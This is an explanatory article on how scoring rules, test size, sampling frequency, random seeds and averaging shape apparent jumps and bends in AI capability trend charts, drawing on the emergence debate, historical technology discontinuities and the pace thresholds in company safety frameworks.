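# How measurement frequency and aggregation shape apparent jumps in AI capability trends

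## What a capability chart shows and what counts as a jump

A capability chart plots what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do against time. Each point is usually one model. The horizontal axis shows its release date, and the vertical axis shows its result on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) or on several benchmarks combined. Researchers, companies and governments use these charts to judge how fast AI is improving and to estimate what it will be able to do in a year or two. Some charts show a steady line, while others show a sudden leap or a line that becomes steeper at some date and stays that way.

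A jump or change in slope on a capability chart can appear because the models really did improve faster, or because of how they were measured. Measurement can make steady improvement look uneven or hide real unevenness. To tell these causes apart, readers need to know how the models' abilities were measured and how the results were turned into the published line.

### From ability to chart

Testers want to measure latent capability, the underlying ability that test scores reflect but nobody can observe directly. They can observe only a model's answers, which depend on that ability but also on the wording of the prompt, the tools and computing time allowed, and some luck.

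A scoring rule then turns each answer into a number. Some rules give partial credit. A threshold metric gives credit only when the answer passes a fixed bar, such as an exact match with the reference answer. Much of the argument over "emergent" abilities, which seem absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, concerns threshold metrics. Evaluators then average the scores over questions and repeated attempts. Some indices also combine many benchmarks into one number per model. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a statistical model that estimates the AI models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together rather than a plain average.

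The analyst must also choose which models to plot. A common choice is the capability frontier, the best score any model had reached by each date, which never falls and rises only when a better model comes out. Next, the analyst chooses the scale of the axis. Equal distances stand for equal numbers of points on a linear axis and for equal ratios on a logarithmic one, so a line that is straight on one axis curves on the other. Logarithmic axes are common in charts of time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate). Last, the analyst fits a trend and decides whether it is a single line or may change at some date, called the breakpoint.

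Nobody can skip these steps, and each can alter the shape of the line while the models stay exactly the same.

### A steady example

In a hypothetical series of models, for example, latent capability rises in a straight line from −2 to +2 on the logit scale over 24 months.

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of success. A model that succeeds three times out of four has odds of 3 to 1. If *p* is the chance of success, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and the logit is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The logit is zero when success and failure are equally likely, positive when success is more likely, and negative when failure is. Adding one to the logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the starting value. Unlike a percentage, which must stay between 0 and 100, the logit has no upper or lower limit, so it can keep rising in a straight line.

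The imaginary models gain one sixth of a logit every month. Their success on a single step, the smallest piece of work that a model can get right or wrong, goes from 12% through 50% to 88%:

| Month | Latent capability (logit) | Odds of success | Success on a single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.14 to 1 | 12% |
| 6 | −1 | 0.37 to 1 | 27% |
| 12 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 18 | +1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
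| 24 | +2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |

Even this score, the simplest kind, rises unevenly. It gains 15 percentage points in the first six months, 23 in each of the next two six-month periods and 15 in the last. Around month 12 it rises by about 4 points a month, compared with fewer than 2 at the start. The curve is steepest there because the score converts an unbounded quantity into a percentage between 0 and 100, not because anything happened to the models that month.

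### Jump, bend and regime shift

A jump is a sudden change in the level of a trend, after which the old slope may resume. A bend is a lasting change in the slope, and an upward bend is an acceleration. The size of a bend is its slope ratio, which is the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it.

Suppose that, in the example, a new training method arrives just after month 12 and adds one logit at once, and that the old pace then resumes. Capability reaches +2 at month 18 and +3 at month 24, and the trend has jumped. If the method instead only doubles the pace from month 12 onwards, capability still reaches +2 at month 18, but it reaches +4 at month 24. In that case the trend has bent, with a slope ratio of 2.

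A tester who measures every six months gets identical readings from the two histories up to month 18, as success on a single step rises from 50% to 88%. The readings differ only at month 24, by one logit. In percentages, that is 95% against 98%, a difference that a test of a hundred questions could easily miss. Monthly measurements would have distinguished the histories much sooner, because a jump appears at its full height in the first month after the change, when a bend has barely affected the readings.

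A regime shift is a lasting change in the process that generates the series. It can appear as a jump, a bend, or a change in variability, such as new models scattering more widely around an unchanged trend line. The shape of the series alone does not establish a regime shift, because one unusually good model or a new scoring rule can produce a jump without any change in the underlying process.

### "Discontinuous" or unprecedented

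Writers on the future of AI often ask whether progress will be "continuous" or "discontinuous". In mathematics, a function is continuous when a small enough change in the input makes as small a change in the output as one likes. Continuity therefore depends on the function's values at every instant, but a capability chart has values only at separate dates. The chart cannot show whether progress was continuous, because both a continuous curve, however steep, and a staircase can be drawn through any finite set of such points.

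Knowing whether a trend is continuous would not help a forecaster much either. An S-shaped curve is continuous but notoriously hard to extrapolate from points on one side of its middle, whereas a staircase with equal steps at equal intervals is discontinuous but easy to predict after a few steps.

In the debate over AI, "continuous" usually refers to the view of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a slightly worse system to come before any extremely capable one. "Discontinuous" refers to the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who considers rare insights with large effects more plausible. But one can model both views as a series of separate steps, small and frequent for Christiano, large and rare for Yudkowsky. Their real disagreement is about how closely future progress will resemble past progress. One proposal is therefore to replace the mathematical terms with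 "regular" for progress that continues the past pattern and "unprecedented" for progress that breaks it.

Progress can be fast without being a jump. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from a fast but continuous one, where takeoff means the period in which AI passes far beyond human ability. Very rapid progress can still fit the existing trend if the record already shows growth that feeds on itself.

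The newer pair of words still leaves open how large a break has to be before it deserves the name.

### Counting jumps in years of progress

One way to put a number on a break comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of the history of technology by a research group that studies the future of AI. The group last revised it substantially in 2020. It kept the word "discontinuity" but gave it a meaning that suits dated records: abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have suggested, with its size given by how many years early the progress came. In the terms used above this is a jump. For a trend that had been rising in a straight line,

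size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ previous yearly rate − years elapsed.

In the group's example, a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, but only five have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the development had reached only 610, the discontinuity would have been zero.

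The subtraction at the end matters for any series with gaps. Under AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a century without progress followed by a century's worth all at once does not count as a discontinuity. A large step on a chart may therefore be only the progress expected over the preceding gap.

Calculating the previous rate takes more judgment than the formula suggests. The researchers assumed linear or exponential growth unless a trend was very clearly something else, and they leaned towards exponential in doubtful cases. They calculated the rate as the average between the first and last points of a chosen stretch, rather than fitting a line. As a rule of thumb for telling a jump from a bend, they kept the old trend after one surprising point and started a new one after two in a row. They called a discontinuity of at least ten years moderate and one of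 at least a hundred years large. They called it robust only if a researcher judged that the earlier trend had been clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it.

That last judgement excludes most of the cases. The group counted 88 discontinuities of at least ten years across 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, and only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced these 14, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first nuclear weapons. The 14 occurred in 12 of the 38 trends.

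The group searched for trends likely to contain breaks, so 12 in 38 is roughly an upper bound on the share for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate study of 50 technologies, found big discontinuities in 12. It estimated that about four would prove large and robust under closer study, though even that might be too high. Large jumps do happen, but a trend picked arbitrarily probably has none on record.

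Many of the breaks were changes in the rate of progress, with or without a jump at the start. In 1987 a new ceramic added about 140 years of progress at once to the record for the highest temperature at which any material superconducts (conducts electricity without resistance). The record also began to rise faster, at 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. The land speed record shows no jump of even ten years when treated as a single straight trend, but its growth rate went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year at about the time of the first jet-propelled cars. The steamship *Great Eastern*, by contrast, seems to have been a jump without faster progress afterward. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), and apparently no one built a larger one for some forty years.

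The *Great Eastern* also shows that the size of a jump depends heavily on the assumed trend. The ship was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships, which stand in for ships in general. But warship size had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

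The choice of what to measure can matter as much. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, brought more than 2,000 years of progress in the speed of sending a 140-character message. But Grace notes that it transmitted so slowly that a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons brought some 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight, but no clear progress in explosive power per unit of cost.

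The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is the case closest to the problems of AI benchmarks. Aeroplanes had been gaining speed and range for 16 years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. When one finally did, the record rose in a single day to about four times the average speed of the fastest liner. Grace points out that if the first aeroplane of 1903 had been able to cross at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Aircraft had improved gradually, and the record jumped because they had to reach a minimum range before their speed counted. Grace adds that in the similar case of intercontinental missiles, someone tracking speed and range separately could plausibly have predicted the jump.

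AI Impacts examined two AI trends and found no discontinuity of ten years in either. One was the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest up to 2012, when it was won by AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom. The other was the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. Ten years is a very high bar for AI. The image-recognition trend had only two years of earlier data, and AI Impacts would not have recorded a step worth three years of progress, which would be startling on a present-day chart. Its unit, years (or months) of progress at the previous rate, suits AI better than its cut-offs do.

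### Why the difference matters

Forecasts extrapolate slopes, so they depend on whether a change is a jump or a bend. In the imaginary series, the jump of one logit brings every later milestone forward by six months. The bend halves the time from month 12 to each later milestone, so it brings distant milestones forward by more than near ones. An analyst at month 18 who mistakes the jump for a bend will draw a line twice as steep as the true one and predict +4 for month 24, when the models will reach only +3. The error will grow with each further month.

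Some AI companies have also written the pace of progress into their safety rules. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, where AI's own contribution to research plausibly explains much of the change. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reached the critical level for self-improvement if it was a superhuman research-scientist agent, or if it caused a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustainably for several months. This second test is stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gave no number and used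 the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The version that replaced it in April 2026 still has a level for models that can substantially accelerate AI development, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

These tests of pace are thresholds for a bend in the trend, meaning a change in its slope. A sudden leap meets OpenAI's threshold only if the faster progress lasts, and all three companies' tests need a baseline slope and a scale for comparing slopes. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI supplied no such scale, since it did not define a generational improvement, explain how to equate one release with another, or specify "several months". The essay proposes replacing the slope with a fixed level. Development would halt once the evaluation organisation METR estimates that models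 can complete tasks that take a person two months, with a 50% success rate. A fixed level needs no baseline rate, so it avoids disputes over whether the trend has bent, but it still depends on a single measure, and an error in that measure would change the date on which the halt is triggered.

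## How scoring rules turn steady improvement into sudden success

The argument over scoring rules began with charts that plotted scores against model size rather than date. Developers often train language models in families that share a design but differ in their number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and in the computation used to train them. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which the small models in a family did no better than chance and the large ones did much better. They called such abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

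One of their curves comes from a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, rising at 68 billion. Another curve shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In three model families, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer scored about as well as random guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion scored substantially higher.

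A capability chart has dates on its horizontal axis instead of sizes, but the scoring works in the same way.

Wei and colleagues saw that the scoring rule might partly explain the sudden rises. They warned that exact match could make small, compounding improvements look like emergence. They checked six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers, using cross-entropy loss, which is low when a model gives the right answer a high probability. The loss was already improving among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought the scoring rule was an incomplete explanation at best, because sudden rises also occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get entirely right, and because the loss did not show at what model size a score would rise sharply.

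### Ten steps, all of them correct

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, put the suspicion into mathematical form. Suppose an answer consists of *L* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a mistake in one step does not change the odds in the others. Then

chance of getting every step right = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*^*L*

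average share of steps right = *p*.

Exact match measures *p*^*L*, the chance of getting all *L* steps of an answer right, while a per-step score measures *p*, the chance of getting one step right. Schaeffer and colleagues used tokens as the steps, which are the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. For illustration, they assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters. Since *p* equals e^(−loss), both *p* and *p*^*L* then rise smoothly, but for a long answer *p*^*L* stays near zero over most of the range before climbing steeply.

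The steady example from the previous section shows how strong the effect is. Latent capability gains one sixth of a logit every month, and the task now has ten steps:

| Month | Success on a single step | Average steps right out of ten | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 1.2 | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| 6 | 27% | 2.7 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 12 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 18 | 73% | 7.3 | 4% |
| 24 | 88% | 8.8 | 28% |

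On an ordinary chart of exact match, these models appear to make no progress for a year and then improve suddenly. If the same pace continued, they would reach 62% at month 30. An analyst who compared the two six-month periods after month 12 would find the second slope more than five times the first and might report an acceleration, although latent capability had risen linearly throughout.

The slope of *p*^*L* is *L* × *p*^(*L*−1), so a small gain in *p* raises exact match more when *p* is already high. One extra percentage point of reliability on each step adds about 0.02 points to exact match at month 12 and about 3.2 points at month 24. Early gains add so little because some other step will almost certainly fail.

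Real errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that gets one step of a problem right is usually more likely to get the others right, which raises the chance of a perfect answer above *p*^*L*. The formula therefore gives the general shape of the curve rather than exact scores.

### Rescoring the same answers

If the scoring rule causes the jump, rescoring the same answers under a different rule should remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete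 or replace to reach the right answer. By this measure, performance improved fairly smoothly with size.

The team next asked whether emergence depended on the task or the scoring rule. BIG-Bench used 39 preferred metrics, and at most five showed any sign of emergence. Two metrics, exact string match and multiple choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand. Multiple choice grade gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and none otherwise.

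Multiple choice grade creates a threshold, even though it involves no multiplication across *L* steps. On a question with two options, a model's score goes from 0 to 1 when its probability for the correct option rises from 49% to 51%. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between that probability and 1, moves only from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied the Brier score to tasks on which LaMDA had shown emergence under multiple choice grade, the emergence disappeared.

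Finally, they deliberately produced emergence in image models, for which they knew of no reports of abrupt changes in ability. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error fell below a cut-off, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly for some choices of cut-off. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a short series correctly.

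The image experiments prove that a scoring rule is enough to create a sharp rise, but not that scoring caused the rises in language models, and the evidence on that point is open to dispute. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that token edit distance measures arithmetic poorly. A model that adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 may be only one token away from the correct answer, 9,724, but it is wrong by 7,000. They also consider the BIG-Bench test for emergence too strict. That test divides the total rise in score by the typical step between neighbouring models, and Schaeffer and colleagues required a result above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump.

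Berti and colleagues add that performance on a few tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, rose sharply even under metrics that give partial credit. The translation example is weaker evidence than it seems, because its metric, BLEU, rewards runs of consecutive words that match a reference translation, so one wrong word can spoil several matches. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU changed sharply in response to small changes in the error rate per token, so a metric can give partial credit and still not rise in proportion to ability.

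Selection is also a problem, because anyone who searches enough combinations of task, metric and model family will find some sharp rises by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues counted at least 220 tasks in BIG-Bench, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, which gives tens of thousands of combinations.

### Too few questions and too few models

Schaeffer and colleagues named two further causes of apparent jumps. One is that a test can't measure a success rate much below one divided by its number of questions. At month 12 of the steady example, a model solves about one ten-step problem in a thousand, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. The tester would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success. A published score of zero may therefore mean anything from complete inability to a success rate of 1% or more.

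When the team generated more arithmetic questions, all four GPT-3 models performed above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the task. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as *p*^*L* predicts. Berti and colleagues are not persuaded, noting that the results are plotted on a logarithmic axis, which makes the curves look smoother, and that accuracy on the longer answers still climbs from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model.

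The other cause of apparent jumps is the shortage of large models. The four GPT-3 models had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next. With no models in between, we can't tell from a chart whether performance climbed gradually or leapt. Likewise, a tester who measured the steady example only at months 12 and 24 would see a rise from 0.1% to 28%, but not how it happened.

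A well-known case shows how much of a jump these two effects and the scoring rule can explain. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli and colleagues, 2022), as cited by Berti and colleagues, reports that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the cube roots of these accuracies give per-digit success rates of about 22%, 43% and 93%. In logits, this is a gain of about 3.0 per tenfold increase in size between the two smaller models and 2.5 between the two larger ones. The 72-point jump is therefore compatible with per-digit ability that grew at a nearly constant rate, or even one that slowed a little. Three data points and a simplifying assumption can't prove that it grew this way, but they show that we can infer little about per-digit ability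 from the jump alone.

### Counting very rare successes

A tester who cannot write thousands of new questions can let a model attempt each question many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a method called PassUntil on this idea in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. The model keeps answering a question until one or two answers pass. The estimated success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. The researchers usually stopped on a question after 100,000 failed attempts. In the steady example at month 6, a single attempt at each of 100 questions would almost certainly produce no successes, while up to 100,000 attempts at each would produce a success on about 18 of them.

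Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. On tasks where ordinary tests would have given the small models zero, they found success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which improved steadily with size. They derived a law for this improvement that closely resembles the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues. If *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and *α* are constants for the task,

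success rate = e^(−*c* × *N*^(−*α*)).

It follows that ln(−ln(success rate)) is a straight line when plotted against ln *N*, and a straight line is easy to extend.

The researchers fitted the law to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the performance of the 2.4 billion parameter model. They predicted a success rate of 5.987% on a set of programming problems called HumanEval, and the model achieved 5.990%. Their other predictions were less exact. On a task of guessing films from emoji, which researchers had often cited as an emergent ability, they predicted 0.31% and the model achieved 0.26%, an error of about a fifth. Even so, they could roughly predict performance on the film task from models that would normally have scored zero.

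Other tasks did not follow the law. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success grew faster than the law predicts, and the growth rate increased with model size. The researchers called this "accelerated emergence". On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so their early progress went undetected.

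Multi-step answers do not explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the law at its own rate, the whole answer improves more slowly than the law, because the easy steps soon stop mattering and the hardest one limits the result. They suggest instead that a model contains several internal mechanisms for the task, and that a better one takes over as models grow. A curve based on two such mechanisms fitted the data well, though they admit that this is only superficial support. PassUntil does not work for multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing among four options already passes a quarter of the time.

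### Thresholds that survive continuous scoring

The most direct reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is to find a threshold even with continuous scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested each model on twelve benchmarks repeatedly during training. They plotted the results against pretraining loss, which is a model's average error in predicting its training text, instead of model size.

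On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size, and then their scores began to climb. Another 28 smaller models, none trained on more than 500 billion tokens, remained close to chance on these four benchmarks.

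Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option showed the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but until the loss reached the threshold, it was no better than the score for guessing evenly. On a four-option question, a model that gives every option 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75 under the version of the formula they used. Before the threshold, the models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding the right ones. A smooth curve under a continuous metric can therefore reflect something other than progress on the task, so the earlier improvement in Brier score does not by itself support Schaeffer and colleagues.

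This is good evidence that scoring rules do not cause every threshold, though it has limits. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curves show a bend rather than a jump. The researchers rescored only the two exams, so it is unclear how much exact match contributed to the threshold in the mathematics problems. The 2.2 figure applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens. Loss also does not always predict ability. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models had matching losses but very different abilities after further training to adapt them to a new language.

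Other researchers have since found abrupt changes in smaller, more controlled settings. Berti and colleagues report that Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies. Below a critical share, a model memorised almost nothing from the biographies, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold. Both thresholds were still visible in the loss on unseen text, which is a continuous measure. They are phase transitions, a term borrowed from physics for cases where a small change in conditions makes a system behave differently, as when water freezes.

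*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks that coincide in several continuous measures, including word length, vocabulary and the distance between probability distributions, so one badly chosen metric could not explain them all. But these measures describe the text that small models write, not their success at a task, and it is uncertain whether such breaks would appear in much larger models' benchmark scores.

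### The luck of the training run

Training the same model twice usually produces two different models, because each run starts from random values and takes the data in a random order. A number called the seed fixes both. Charts that compare models of different sizes usually show only one run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of runs at each size to see the variation that single runs can't show.

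In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some runs had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not, with few in between. A chart with one run per size could show a smooth rise or a sudden leap depending on the random seeds, even with the same training data and settings.

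The typical result jumped at a certain size, as in the published charts of emergence, but the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually. The underlying pattern changed abruptly only once, at an earlier point, the smallest size at which any run could succeed. The single cluster of failures split in two there, but most runs still failed. A chart with one run per size could therefore put the threshold in the wrong place.

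Zhao and colleagues then replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the worst loss on any token in the answer, and still found two clusters. They also found two clusters when they tested Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They reset the top layer 80 times with different seeds, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mix, almost every run of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10%, some runs stayed near zero while others reached 25% or more, and the loss also formed two clusters. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored at about chance level or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level with only 10%.

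The low cluster scored below the 25% that guessing would earn because its models had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. According to Zhao and colleagues, scores on MMLU rise suddenly when models learn this format. If so, the rises are real, but they may reflect a sudden gain in skill at taking the exam rather than in knowledge of its 57 subjects. Learning the format may also explain part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU, but not the one on the mathematics problems, which are not multiple-choice.

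These results partly support both sides. A model either has the skill or lacks it, so the jump from one model to the next can be real and remain when the metric changes. But the process that produces the models may be growing steadily more likely to produce one with the skill. A capability chart of released models has the same weakness as the charts of model size, because each point is one final product and outsiders don't know how a second attempt would have turned out. It is unknown whether the largest models behave this way, because training them hundreds of times would cost far too much.

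### Thousands of models at once

Most evidence for emergence came from a few model families. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Breaking Myths in LLM Scaling and Emergent Abilities*, instead analysed thousands of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that tested every model in the same way. Berti and colleagues report that the study used 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition as model size increased. The fitted curves were continuous but uneven, with waves and U-shapes. Gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones.

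Sun and Wang included an impressive number of models, but their method was not well suited to finding jumps. They used generalised additive models, which fit a smooth curve through scattered points and tend to round off sharp corners. Pooling many model families has a similar effect if each family has a threshold at a different size, because the combined curve then rises gradually. Averaging over questions can hide a jump for the same reason.

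The make-up of the leaderboard matters too. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024), an earlier study of the same 1,186 models, reports that about 63% were fine-tuned versions (existing models trained further) and 54% used the architecture of Meta's Llama. Many of the models were therefore closely related rather than independent observations. Nearly nine in ten had 13 billion parameters or fewer, whereas most of the rises that Wei and colleagues listed began at 13 billion or above.

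Size had also become a poor measure of progress by then. Du and colleagues note that a Llama model with 13 billion parameters could beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on MMLU because of more and better training data. Any size threshold would therefore have moved, by a different amount in each model family. Sun and Wang's result shows that abilities do not switch on at a particular parameter count across a broad population of models, but it does not rule out sudden gains within one family or from one release to the next.

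### How much a jump in a threshold score proves

A sharp rise in exact match is weak evidence of a jump in capability because steady improvement would also produce a sharp rise. Suppose the ten-step models had received the extra logit from the previous section just after month 12. Exact match would then be 28% at month 18 and 62% at month 24, instead of 4% and 28%. Both histories look like sudden success after a year of failure. An analyst could tell them apart by the success rate on single steps, which at month 18 is 88% with the extra logit and 73% without it.

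The same rule can also hide a real jump. If the extra logit had arrived at the start, exact match would have gone from 1 in 1.7 billion to 1 in 500,000, and every ordinary test would have recorded zero before and after. A threshold metric registers changes only when ability is already near the threshold. A flat line at zero therefore doesn't by itself show stagnation, just as a steep rise doesn't by itself show a breakthrough.

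None of this shows that capability always grows smoothly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the measures underlying accuracy follow a smooth, predictable power law, which is more than the evidence supports. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported abilities were mirages, and said that language models may well have emergent abilities. The thresholds that Du and colleagues found and the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found are the best evidence so far that some models do.

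Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, doubt that score curves can show whether an ability is emergent. Berti and colleagues explain that, on this view, a claim of emergence requires evidence that the network has reorganised itself internally in a way that allows a simpler description of how it produces the behaviour. Researchers have met this demanding standard for only a handful of abilities. A curve on a capability chart, whether smooth or sharp, does not show what happened inside the model.

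The task itself sometimes sets the threshold, rather than the tester choosing it arbitrarily. A program that fails its tests is of little use even if most of its lines are correct, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. A model that improves gradually can therefore become useful quite suddenly. Hu and colleagues object to continuous metrics on these grounds, arguing that they give little insight into the success rates evaluators care about. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly treats the dispute as partly about what counts as mastering a task, and not only about the mathematical form of the score.

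The gap between single-step accuracy and whole-task success grows with the length of the task. On a task of 100 independent steps, a model that gets 98% of steps right completes the task 13% of the time. At 99% accuracy per step, it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. A chart of single-step accuracy would show almost no progress over this range, even though users would see an unreliable tool become dependable.

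A forecaster therefore needs both scores. The success rate per step is easier to extrapolate, and the formula *p*^*L* then gives a rough date at which whole tasks will start to succeed. In practice, forecasters seldom know how many steps a task has or how strongly the errors depend on one another. This is one reason for the computer scientist Tianshi Li's objection, reported by Quanta Magazine in 2024, that the critique does not predict which metrics will jump. A rise that looks gradual once someone has found the right scale can still surprise everyone who was watching the published score.

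## How averaging and combined indices hide or create jumps

Averaging scores over many questions or benchmarks can make a series of sudden gains look like steady progress. It can also produce a jump or a bend while ability grows steadily, especially when the set of questions changes.

### Many sudden steps, one smooth line

Suppose a test covers 100 skills, with one question for each. Models go from always wrong to always right on each skill within a month, and these jumps are spread at random over 24 months. The average score then rises by about 4 points a month, with most monthly gains between 2 and 6 points. With 10,000 skills, nearly every monthly gain would be between 3.8 and 4.6 points, and the average would look like a straight line even though accuracy on every skill jumped from 0 to 100%.

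The average rose smoothly because the skills arrived on different dates. If one change in training had produced 30 of the 100 skills in the same month, the average would have jumped by 30 points. A smooth average is therefore evidence that the skills did not arrive together, but not that any of them grew gradually.

### The quantization model

As developers add parameters or training data, a language model's average error in predicting text falls roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase cuts the error by about the same proportion. Yet some abilities seem to appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) proposed that the smooth curve is an average of sudden steps.

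They assumed that predicting text requires a long list of indivisible skills and pieces of knowledge, which they called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. They also assumed that the frequency with which text calls for each quantum follows a power law. If *k* is a quantum's rank on the list and *α* is a positive constant,

frequency of quantum *k* ∝ *k*^(−(*α*+1)).

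With *α* = 1, text requires the second quantum a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth quantum a hundredth as often.

In the simplest version, lacking a quantum adds the same amount of error each time the text calls for it. The avoidable error of a model that has learned the first *n* quanta is then proportional to the combined frequency of all the others:

avoidable error ∝ (*n*+1)^(−(*α*+1)) + (*n*+2)^(−(*α*+1)) + … ≈ *n*^(−*α*) ÷ *α*.

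This is a power law in the number of quanta. With *α* = 1, the first quantum removes 61% of the avoidable error, while the hundredth removes 0.006%. A model with 10 quanta still has 5.8% of the avoidable error, one with 100 has 0.6%, and one with 1,000 has 0.06%. The true curve falls in discrete steps, but after the first few, the steps are too small to see.

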